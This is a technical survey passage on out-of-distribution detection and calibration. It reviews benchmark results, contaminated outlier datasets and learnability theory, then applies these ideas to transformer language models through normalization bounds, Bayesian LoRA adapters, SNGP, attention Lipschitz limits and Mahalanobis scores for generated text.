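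A single dataset can contain both near and far outliers. Winkens and colleagues ranked the classes of CIFAR-100 by their similarity to CIFAR-10. Leopards ranked as near, because CIFAR-10 has cats and dogs, while oak trees and oranges ranked as far. *FlowCon* (2024) therefore treats CIFAR-100 as a mixture of near and far outliers for a CIFAR-10 classifier, whereas OpenOOD counts it as near. *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection* (2022) separates near from far outliers at a CLP of −6.5. For a digit classifier shown pictures of clothing, all the values lie between −7.26 and −7.15, which makes the clothing far OOD.

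### OpenOOD: progress on far outliers, little on near ones

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared about 40 methods on the same networks and outlier sets. For CIFAR, it grouped the outlier sets by content, with pictures of other objects counted as near and digits, textures and scenes as far. ImageNet's thousand classes are too varied for this, so the paper grouped its outlier sets by how hard they were to detect. Near outliers are therefore harder on ImageNet by definition, but the size of the gap and the rate of progress on near and far outliers are informative.

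The table gives average AUROC for some of the methods. ReAct caps unusually large activations. ASH removes most of the activations in a late layer and adjusts the rest.

| | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 88.0% | 90.7% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2% | 89.7% | 55.4% | 74.3% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8% | 92.2% | 77.0% | 86.4% |
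| Nearest neighbours | 90.6% | 93.0% | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| Generalized ODIN | 89.1% | 95.5% | 70.8% | 85.5% |
| ReAct | 87.1% | 90.4% | 77.4% | 93.7% |
| ASH | 75.3% | 78.5% | 78.2% | 95.7% |

ASH is the best of these methods on ImageNet but the worst on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, it improves on plain confidence by more than 10 points for far outliers but by only about 2 for near ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is partly because earlier researchers designed and tested their methods mainly on far outliers. AugMix, which alters the training images, raised near-OOD AUROC by only 1.5 points for plain confidence but by 4 points for ASH, to 82.2%.

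On CIFAR-100, near outliers are easier to detect than far ones, the reverse of the usual order. The AUROC of confidence is 2.5 points higher for near outliers. Outlier exposure widens the difference to about 7 points (88.3% against 81.4%) because its training outliers resemble one of the near test sets. How hard an outlier is to detect therefore depends on the network and its training as well as on the outlier's content.

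Zhang and colleagues also ran a harder test that counted blurred, restyled and newly collected pictures of the training classes as familiar. The near-OOD AUROC of confidence on ImageNet fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. Detectors often respond to a change in picture quality as they would to a new kind of object.

These figures date from 2023, but researchers were still using them as baselines in late 2025. *RankOOD* lists the near-OOD results for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, where the choice of score makes little difference on average. Average AUROC was 83.9% for confidence and 84.2% for both temperature-scaled confidence and relative Mahalanobis distance. At a threshold that catches 95% of the near outliers, each score also flags about half of the familiar images.

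### Many "outliers" contained familiar objects

Some apparent errors in outlier detection on ImageNet are not errors, because the supposed outliers contain objects from ImageNet's own classes. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) inspected 400 random images from each of the common outlier sets for ImageNet-1K. They found objects from its thousand classes in 59.5% of the images from Places, 57.0% from Species, 25.6% from Textures and 20.2% from ImageNet-O. The percentages were lowest for iNaturalist's plants, at 2.5%, and OpenImage-O, at 4.9%.

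Sometimes the labels overlap, as with the hayfield class in Places and the hay class in ImageNet. Other pictures happen to include a familiar object, such as a plate beside a table knife. A better classifier is more likely to recognise such an object, and the benchmark then counts its justified confidence as a mistake. On a cleaned sample from Species, a vision transformer's FPR@95 was 25.6 points lower with confidence as the score and 33.2 points lower with the Mahalanobis score.

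The contamination also affects OpenOOD's near-OOD results for ImageNet, which average over two sets. One is SSB-hard, where Bitterwolf and colleagues found familiar objects in 41.6% of the images. A detector that ranked every true outlier correctly, but treated the contaminated images like any other familiar image, would have an AUROC of 0.584 + 0.416/2 = 79% on SSB-hard and an FPR@95 of about 40%. Its AUROC would average only 90% over the two sets, so a near-OOD AUROC of 78% is less poor than it looks.

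The other set is NINCO, which Bitterwolf and colleagues built to replace the contaminated ones. It has 5,879 images in 64 classes, and they checked each image. Even their best detector, a pretrained vision transformer with the Mahalanobis score, accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which it tended to classify as sea lions, and 84% of the doughnuts, which it classified as bagels. The seals can be distinguished, since a transformer trained on the larger ImageNet-21K, which has a fur seal class, identified 92% of them.

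Contaminated sets are still in use. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) recommends ImageNet-O as a valuable benchmark, even though it also calls NINCO reliable and describes ImageNet-OOD, a manually curated set of 31,807 images.

### Black images as unit tests

Bitterwolf and colleagues also made 17 kinds of simple synthetic image that any detector should reject, such as plain black, white and grey ones. A camera fault or a covered lens could easily produce a black image. The researchers call these synthetic images unit tests, after the small checks programmers run on each part of a program. They recommend reporting the number of failed tests separately, because an average over many outlier sets can hide a complete failure on one.

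Many detectors that did well on photographs failed. With the Mahalanobis score, a ConvNeXt network accepted every black, white and grey image, whether or not it was pretrained on ImageNet-21K, but with ordinary confidence it accepted none. Three scores that use the network's features (Mahalanobis, relative Mahalanobis and ViM, which combines features with logits) each failed several tests on at least 21 of 26 networks.

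A black image also shows that an input can be strange without being far away. Scaling any photograph by zero produces a black image, so it is the starting point of every ray along which confidence tends to 1. The proof of that limit concerns points far along the ray and does not apply to the black image.

### Pretraining helped with near outliers

The largest early improvement in detecting near outliers came from better features. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) took networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, fine-tuned them to classify CIFAR-100, and measured the AUROC for detecting CIFAR-10 images. The best earlier AUROC on this task was about 85%.

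| Network | CIFAR-100 accuracy | AUROC, confidence | AUROC, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 87.0% | 81.2% | 81.7% |
| ResNet-101, wider | 91.6% | 83.7% | 90.1% |
| Vision transformer | 91.0% | 91.9% | 95.5% |
| Vision transformer, fine-tuning stopped early | 88.7% | 88.8% | 93.1% |
| Vision transformer, pretrained without labels | 89.0% | 81.3% | 88.8% |

A ResNet-transformer hybrid reached 96.2%. Fort and colleagues tried the task themselves and estimated human performance at 96%, although they had to remember only CIFAR-10's ten classes.

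The last two rows are the best evidence that features matter more here than behaviour in the limit. The two networks have the same architecture and almost the same accuracy, but they were pretrained differently and so have different features, and the AUROC of their confidence differs by 7.5 points. When Fort and colleagues trained a simple classifier on these features to separate the two datasets, using one example image from each outlier class, AUROC rose to 98.7%.

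Bitterwolf and colleagues found on NINCO that pretraining on ImageNet-21K did not particularly favour the outlier classes that overlap with that dataset, which suggests that the overlap does not explain why the pretrained networks do well. They also found that the type of pretraining matters, since several networks pretrained in other ways were among the most accurate but detected outliers surprisingly poorly. Zhang and colleagues saw no clear advantage for transformers over ResNets when both had trained only on ImageNet-1K, so a transformer architecture alone is not enough.

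### No detector can learn to catch every outlier

There are two general objections to detecting outliers with a model trained only on familiar data, and the first is mathematical. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022). Its setting is a family of possible situations, each consisting of a familiar distribution and an outlier distribution. The learner trains on n familiar examples and no outliers. Detection is learnable if some algorithm's expected error approaches the best achievable error as n grows, at a rate that holds for every situation in the family.

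If the family includes all situations, detection is not learnable, because familiar inputs and outliers can overlap. Even if overlap is forbidden, detection with fully connected networks is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, but there are 256³⁰⁷² possible CIFAR images, so this is of little practical help. Detection is hard because the same training data fit many different outlier distributions. For example, photographs of twenty dog breeds do not determine whether an odd-looking dog is an unusual member of one of them or belongs to a twenty-first. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect a universal detector, although their theory allows learning when outliers clearly differ from the training images in both content and style.

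Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, make the distinction between near and far precise. They confirm that keeping outliers from overlapping the familiar distribution is not enough to make detection learnable, even if the number of examples needed can vary by situation. But detection becomes learnable if outliers are always more than a known distance τ from the familiar distribution. The algorithm accepts inputs within τ of a training example and rejects all others. It never accepts an outlier, and its false alarms disappear as training examples fill the familiar region.

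For example, suppose familiar inputs lie between 0 and 1, τ is 0.1, and the range is divided into ten intervals of length 0.1. The algorithm can reject a familiar input only if no training example fell in the same interval. With 1,000 examples, the chance of this is below 0.4%, however the inputs are distributed. This argument doesn't help with raw images, because in 3,072 dimensions even cutting each pixel's range in half gives 2³⁰⁷² cells. In practice, the gap has to exist in a feature space, so the method again depends on choosing the features well.

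### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

The other objection is conceptual. Li, Lu and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither a classifier's confidence nor feature distance measures whether an input comes from a different distribution. In their view, confidence measures whether the model is unsure which familiar class to choose, and feature distance measures whether the features are unusual.

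A network trained to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks had no reason to learn what separates a dog from a cat. When it was shown dogs, their features overlapped with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%. Confidence can also be low on inputs that are not outliers. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so a network is rightly unsure about them. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was about 60%.

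The errors of a linear classifier trained on the features of both familiar images and outliers give a rough lower bound on the error of any score computed from those features. Even for DINOv2, a very large pretrained transformer, this bound was over 5% on ImageNet-OOD. Irrelevant features caused much of the error above the bound. Choosing the best feature directions for a given outlier set raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 points on average, but those directions made detection worse on other sets.

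They also criticise Bayesian methods because more training data makes the weights more certain, so a last-layer Laplace approximation behaves more like the plain network. In their experiment, the approximation became worse at detecting outliers as the training set grew, although the outliers were no less unusual.

Some of Li and colleagues' evidence is weaker than the rest. They report that every confidence-based score performed near chance on the "striped" pictures from Textures, but Bitterwolf and colleagues had found that these pictures often show zebras, an ImageNet class. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that extensive pretraining over many classes generally improves detection. Their floor of 5% means that a large network's features contain most of the information needed to separate even difficult outliers.

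The objection is also weaker if the aim is for confidence to reflect how likely the classifier is to be right. A classifier should have low confidence on a photograph of several objects, even though a benchmark for outlier detection penalises this. High confidence that a dog is a cat is a mistake under either aim. Li and colleagues recommend first deciding whether a system should flag unfamiliar conditions or cope with them, since a user may want a scan from a new hospital classified rather than rejected.

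### Where distance in input space still matters

Neither objection applies to inputs that are simply far away. Such inputs meet Garov and Chaudhuri's condition, and the user does not have to guess what they look like. They are rare among images but can occur where values have no natural bounds, as with sensor readings, sums of money or concentrations in a blood sample.

Suppose a thermometer in a factory normally reads between 15 and 25 degrees, and its software records 9,999 when it loses the signal. If the gap between two logits is zero at 20 degrees and grows by 0.4 per degree, the faulty reading produces a gap of about 4,000, and a computer rounds the confidence to exactly 1. Replacing the reading with the nearest normal value, 25, gives a confidence of 0.88, which looks like an ordinary prediction and hides the fault. A rule that flags any reading outside the normal range works better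 and takes almost no computation.

Replacing range checks with a theorem is harder than it may seem, but range checks miss unusual combinations of values. Suppose two measurements each run from 0 to 1,000 and are always nearly equal in the training data. The input (900, 100) passes both range checks, although it is about 566 from the nearest possible training point. The cubic Gaussian process would miss it too. With the data centred at (500, 500), its variance depends only on how far each coordinate is from 500, so it is the same at (900, 100) as at the familiar point (900, 900). An RBF network of suitable width would give (900, 100) a nearly uniform prediction because it measures distance to the training data.

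## Applying the remedies to large pretrained transformers

Range checks and distances between raw inputs make sense for temperature readings and blood test results, but not for text. Most of the remedies come from work on small image classifiers, while current language models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a vector. Its attention layers then repeatedly update each vector with a weighted average of information from the others. A language model is a classifier, because at each step it gives a probability to every token that could come next. But its logits are bounded, and its inputs cannot move away from the training data along a ray.

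### Normalization bounds the logits

Virtually all widely used language models normalize their activations just before computing the logits. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, describe a common version, which turns a vector h of d activations into

ĥ = h / √(ε + average of h_j²)

The tiny number ε prevents division by zero. Whatever the length of h, the length of ĥ is almost exactly √d, so ĥ lies on a sphere. The model then rescales each entry by a learned factor and multiplies the result by a matrix to get the logits. These steps stretch the sphere into an ellipsoid. Finlayson and colleagues confirmed this on four open-weight models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3, finding that each model's outputs lay far closer to its own ellipsoid than to any other model's.

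The logits are therefore bounded. The network also isn't piecewise affine, because normalization divides by a length and attention contains a softmax, so the theorem of Hein and colleagues does not apply. If we scaled up the input to a vision transformer that normalizes before every block, its prediction would generally settle to a constant, much like that of a cosine classifier with a fixed scale.

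That constant prediction can still be very confident. Let w_k be the output weights of token k, including the learned factors. Ignoring offsets, the logit of token k can exceed that of token l by at most √d × ‖w_k − w_l‖. Llama-2-7B has d = 4,096, so if the two weight vectors are 1 unit apart, the difference can reach 64. With only two candidate tokens, a difference of 64 would put the probability of the more likely one within 10⁻²⁷ of 1. Normalization therefore bounds a transformer's confidence below 1 without any remedy, but it does not push predictions towards uniform on unfamiliar inputs.

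### Distance between texts has to come from features

Tokens come from a finite list, and a word such as "dog" cannot be multiplied by 1,000. If texts also have a maximum length, only finitely many are possible. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out that the inputs are then bounded.

Distance between raw token vectors is also a poor guide to meaning. "The scan shows a tumour" and "The scan shows no tumour" differ by one word but have opposite meanings, while a paraphrase can change every word and keep the meaning. *Deep Classifiers with Label Noise Modeling and Distance Awareness* (2021) argues that training pushes a network toward features in which distances are more meaningful.

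Normalization limits what those distances can detect. Before the learned rescaling, every token's final vector has nearly the same length, so the vectors differ almost only in direction. Averaging them over a text can shorten the result but not lengthen it. An unfamiliar text therefore cannot be detected by enormous features, as scaled noise can be in a ReLU network.

### Gaussian distributions on adapters

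Practitioners often adapt a pretrained model to a task with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix W₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has 4,096 rows and columns and the rank is 8, A and B have 65,536 entries between them, compared with 16.8 million in W₀. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, note that large pretrained models are fairly well calibrated but often become overconfident when fine-tuned on small datasets. Their method, Laplace-LoRA, fits a Laplace approximation to the adapters alone:

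1. Fine-tune A and B as usual.
2. Estimate the curvature of the loss with Kronecker factors. For each thin matrix, one factor has only 8 rows and columns but the other has 4,096, as many as W₀, so the method stores a low-rank approximation of the larger factor.
3. For a new question, treat the logits as linear in the adapter weights near their trained values. This gives the logits a Gaussian distribution.
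4. Draw samples of the logits and average the softmax probabilities. The probit formula did considerably worse here, perhaps because it ignores correlations between logits.

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, then tested it on questions about computer science, engineering, law and health. With ordinary adapters, it was right 42% of the time and its calibration error was 35.5%, which implies an average confidence of about 78%. Laplace-LoRA reduced the calibration error to 21.0%. Averaging three separately trained sets of adapters reduced it only to 31.5%, and Monte Carlo dropout only to 35.0%.

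A Laplace approximation on the output layer's adapter alone left the error at 34.3%, because the uncertainty in earlier layers mattered more here. Kristiadi and colleagues had found that a Gaussian on the last layer was enough to bound confidence, but a transformer's logits are bounded anyway. The prior variance, which Yang and colleagues chose by marginal likelihood in this test, also matters. When they chose it with held-out labels and measured calibration on the fine-tuning tasks, the last-layer version did nearly as well as the full one. Averaged over six tasks, the error was 5.4% for the last-layer version, 4.8% for the full version and 18.0% for ordinary adapters.

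Fitting the approximation added between 2% and 14% to fine-tuning time and at most 5% to memory, even though Yang and colleagues computed the curvature ten times instead of once. Prediction has a higher overhead because it requires the gradients of the logits with respect to the adapter weights.

Later methods learn the distribution during fine-tuning. BLoB (2024) learns a mean and a variance for every entry of A. *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) instead generates each thin matrix from a random nine-by-nine matrix, using a construction borrowed from Gaussian processes with inducing points. This adds 0.42 million parameters to the adapters' 4.48 million and makes training take 1.23 times as long.

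The table averages their results for Llama-2-7B. The ARC tests contain questions similar to OpenBookQA's, and the specialist subjects are the four above.

| | Ordinary adapters | Temperature scaling | Laplace-LoRA | BLoB | Bayesian-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, six fine-tuning tasks | 18.0% | 6.4% | 4.8% | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| Calibration error, two ARC tests | 19.0% | 7.9% | 4.3% | 7.5% | 6.7% |
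| Calibration error, four specialist subjects | 35.5% | 18.2% | 17.2% | 19.2% | 15.2% |
| Relative prediction time | 1 | about 1 | 4.4 | 6.3 | 2.8 |

Temperature scaling provides most of the improvement over ordinary adapters. On the specialist subjects, its error varied by about 5 points between training runs, more than the average gap between it and any of the Bayesian methods. Bayesian-LoRA was the best calibrated on only two of the six fine-tuning tasks. Lin and colleagues also trained it with label smoothing, which sets the target probability of the correct answer below 1 and may account for part of its advantage.

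The gap is larger on mathematical problems, where the model writes out its reasoning. For Qwen2.5-14B, calibration error was 12.2% with ordinary fine-tuning, 10.7% with temperature scaling, 7.1% with Laplace-LoRA and 5.8% with Bayesian-LoRA. For a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, the errors were 9.0%, 8.9%, 7.1% and 6.3%, in the same order.

### When temperature scaling is enough

Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, compared these methods on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and on versions that also accept images. They argue that the usual question sets are a poor test because fine-tuning barely changes the model's knowledge. On ARC-Challenge, for example, accuracy rose only from 91.2% to 91.8%, so a Bayesian adapter could do little except recalibrate existing answers. On OpenBookQA, temperature scaling was about as good as BLoB at every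 model size.

In a ReLU classifier, logit gaps grow without bound far from the training data, so confidence still approaches 1 at any fixed temperature. A transformer's logit gaps are bounded, and text never gets far enough from the training data for the limit to matter. However, a single temperature still assigns the same confidence to any two questions with the same logits, even if one answer is less reliable.

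Samplawski and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on nested training sets of increasing size. Bayesian adapters gave better probabilities than the other methods on the small sets, but the results of all methods converged as the sets grew. This fits the Laplace formula, since more data narrows the Gaussian.

They also added noise to radiology images and asked a fine-tuned model questions about them. As the noise increased, accuracy fell sharply for every method. Models with ordinary adapters remained confident in their wrong answers, while the Bayesian models and the model with temperature scaling became much less certain.

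The Bayesian methods had a clearer advantage when the model's uncertainty determined which examples to label next. All of them except Laplace-LoRA reached a better log-likelihood than ordinary fine-tuning at matching graphs to equations. Samplawski and colleagues suspect that Laplace-LoRA's curvature estimates were poor because the training sets were so small. Laplace-LoRA also needed far more memory for prediction than the other methods, and the gap grew with model size. The methods that sample weights avoid this memory use but run the whole network ten times per prediction. Samplawski and colleagues recommend that users who only want calibrated answers collect a validation set and fit a temperature.

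### Gaussian process outputs on transformers

SNGP's output layer needs only a vector of features, so it can be added to a transformer without changing the attention layers. Liu and colleagues used BERT, an early transformer for text, in their text-request test, where an ensemble of SNGP models also did better than other kinds of ensemble. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* ranks SNGP among the strongest single-model methods, but notes that it does not capture the uncertainty that comes from training runs reaching different solutions. *Plex* (2022) takes a related approach, adding extensions to large pretrained models to make them more reliable.

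The smaller version of BERT has 768 features, and two of its feature vectors, normalized to length √768, are about √(2 × 768) ≈ 39 apart if their directions are unrelated. SNGP's kernel, exp(−distance²/2), is effectively zero at that distance, so the features need rescaling before the kernel gives a fairly similar text a noticeably higher value than an unrelated one.

SNGP is harder to apply to text generation. Its 1,024 random features give a covariance matrix with about a million entries. Storing one such matrix for each of 100,000 vocabulary tokens would take about 100 billion numbers, more than most open-weight models have parameters. The method therefore suits classifiers with few classes better than text generators.

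### Why spectral normalization does not control attention

Spectral normalization, the other half of SNGP, relies on limiting how much each layer can stretch distances. Limiting the weights is enough to do this in an ordinary layer, but not in attention, where the inputs multiply each other and so act partly as weights themselves.

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that standard dot-product attention has no finite stretching limit on unbounded inputs. Their argument is easiest to follow when each token is a single number x_i. Token i gives token j a weight proportional to exp(a x_i x_j), where a comes from the trained weights, and outputs the weighted average of all tokens. Now set x_i to zero:

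1. All the exponents are zero, so every token gets the same weight and the output is the plain average.
2. A small change in x_i shifts weight towards large tokens or towards small ones.
3. The farther apart the tokens are, the more this shift changes the average. For N tokens, the output changes at a rate of a × (variance of the tokens) + 1/N.

With a = 1, this rate is 1 for tokens at 0, 1 and −1, 67 for tokens at 0, 10 and −10, and 6,667 for tokens at 0, 100 and −100. The trained weights are the same in all three cases, so no limit on a single weight matrix can determine the rate in advance.

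When inputs are bounded, there is a finite limit on how much attention can stretch distances, and normalization before each attention layer bounds them. But *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the known limits grow with the length of the text and the size of its token vectors. Normalization also distorts distances. With ε = 10⁻⁵, it can stretch distances between tiny vectors by a factor of about 316, and it maps h and 2h to almost the same point when both are long. The skip connections around the attention blocks preserve some of the distance that normalization would otherwise remove, but the final normalization has no skip connection.

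Kim and colleagues therefore propose replacing the dot product with a squared distance, so that a token attends most to tokens near it. If the same matrix transforms both tokens before the comparison, the new attention has a finite stretching limit on all inputs. The limit still grows with the number of tokens N, roughly as √N log N for Euclidean distance. Using this attention requires training a new transformer rather than modifying an existing one.

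### Lipschitz-constrained transformers lose accuracy

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, trained language models under a stretching limit that held throughout training. They removed normalization, shrank the attention exponents, and capped the spectral norm of the weights after every step. They also changed the skip connections. With N blocks, each block outputs

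((N − 1)/N) × x + (1/N) × block(x)

If the block never stretches distances, this sum doesn't either, and it keeps at least (N − 2)/N of any distance. Twelve such blocks in a row would therefore keep at least 11%, compared with the 0.1% guaranteed in the earlier example of ten residual blocks with α = 0.5. In theory, this design preserves distances as SNGP requires.

Limiting the stretching factor greatly reduces accuracy. A model with 145 million parameters and a total limit of 10 predicted the next token correctly 21.2% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained model. To match the unconstrained model, Newhouse and colleagues trained on four times as much text and had to loosen the weight limits until the guaranteed stretching factor reached 10²⁶⁴, which is so large that it rules out practically nothing.

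These limits are calculated by multiplying the worst cases of all the layers, and the trained model behaved much better than its limit guaranteed. The constrained model trained stably without normalization, and its largest activation on a test batch was 160, compared with 148,480 in the unconstrained model. A tiny model with a limit below 2 predicted Shakespeare's text with 60% accuracy. But these experiments measured accuracy and stability, not uncertainty, so they don't establish that the constraints make a transformer less confident on unfamiliar text.

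### Distance scores for generated text

A distance score does not require retraining the model. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) adapts the relative Mahalanobis distance to models that summarise or translate. The method averages the final-layer token vectors of either the input text or the generated text into one feature vector. Since these tasks have no classes, it fits one Gaussian to the task's training examples and another to broad background text from the web. The score is the feature vector's distance to the first Gaussian minus its distance to the second.

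Their summarisation model was trained on BBC news articles. The table gives the AUROC for recognising articles from two other news collections, and the average AUROC for three sets of informal text (forum threads, chats and Reddit stories). Perplexity, the usual measure of a language model's uncertainty, is the exponential of the average −log p of the generated tokens.

| Score | CNN and Daily Mail | Newsroom | Informal text |
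|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 42.4% | 66.5% | 85.3% |
| Mahalanobis, input | 65.1% | 79.9% | 98.2% |
| Relative Mahalanobis, input | 82.8% | 93.0% | 99.8% |
| Mahalanobis, generated summary | 94.4% | 93.3% | 98.1% |
| Relative Mahalanobis, generated summary | 95.8% | 96.2% | 99.6% |

Perplexity does worse than chance on the first collection, so the model was more certain of its summaries there than on BBC articles. A common failure was to summarise a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted". A stock sentence like this is probably easy to predict once the model has started writing it, so its perplexity is a poor indicator of whether it fits the article.

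The distance scores failed on legal text given to a translation model. The input's relative distance had an AUROC of 38.9%, compared with 84.0% for medical text. Nearly half of the distinct words in the legal text also appeared in the training data, the highest share of any test set, which may explain why its features resembled those of the training text.

### No obvious outlier set for a model trained on the web

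Outlier exposure, CCU and PreLoad all need examples from outside the training distribution. These are easy to find for a classifier of BBC articles, but a general language model may have been pretrained on news, law, chat logs and most other kinds of public text. Training it to be uncertain on any of these would make it worse at something it can already do. A uniform prediction also isn't useful for writing, because sampling from it produces random tokens, so the practical equivalent is to withhold the answer.

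Distance scores need a reference set, which is usually missing for large pretrained models. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, point out that pretraining data are enormous and usually not public. Even if the data were available, an input close to them would not guarantee a good answer, because a model can do badly on parts of its own training data. Vazhentsev and colleagues also note that distance scores for whole texts had performed poorly on large language models.

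Their method therefore measures distance from correct answers:

1. Collect prompts, generate answers, and grade them.
2. For each layer, fit a Gaussian to the token vectors from the answers that pass.
3. For a new answer, compute each token's Mahalanobis distance in each layer and average over the tokens.
4. Combine the layers' scores and the answer's probability with a linear regression trained to predict quality.

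Vazhentsev and colleagues tested this method on Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 with eleven datasets and report substantial improvements over existing methods. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) adds the distance to incorrect answers and trains a calibrator on both distances and the model's confidence. Both methods use graded answers instead of an outlier set, so a user needs examples of correct answers and, for the second method, incorrect ones.

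### An unfamiliar input is not a wrong answer

These methods fit correct answers, so they estimate the chance of a mistake, which can differ greatly from how unfamiliar the input is. For example, a model can summarise a new kind of article well and still fail at a familiar type of arithmetic problem.

Ren and colleagues measured the difference with human ratings of summaries. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair and 0 if they are unrelated.

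| Correlation with human ratings | BBC articles only | All collections together |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, generated summary | 0.053 | 0.385 |
| Both combined | 0.250 | 0.415 |

On BBC articles, the distance score has almost no relation to quality, although it is excellent at recognising articles from other collections. It becomes useful when the collections are mixed, because summaries of unfamiliar text tend to be worse. Perplexity is instead weak on unfamiliar text, and its correlation with quality fell to 0.068 on chats. The combined score is the sum of an input's percentile ranks on the two measures. If the system withholds the summaries with the highest combined scores, it starts with those of chats and Reddit stories, and it withholds almost none of the BBC and CNN summaries until it has withheld about 30% of all summaries.

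Another approach, semantic entropy, compares answers by meaning. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.3 and "The capital is Paris" with 0.2. The entropy over these strings is 1.03, which suggests uncertainty even though all three answers mean the same thing. Semantic entropy, which *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) describes, first adds up the probabilities of equivalent answers, so here it is zero. It would also be zero if the model answered "Lyon" every time, so it can't detect an error that the model makes consistently.
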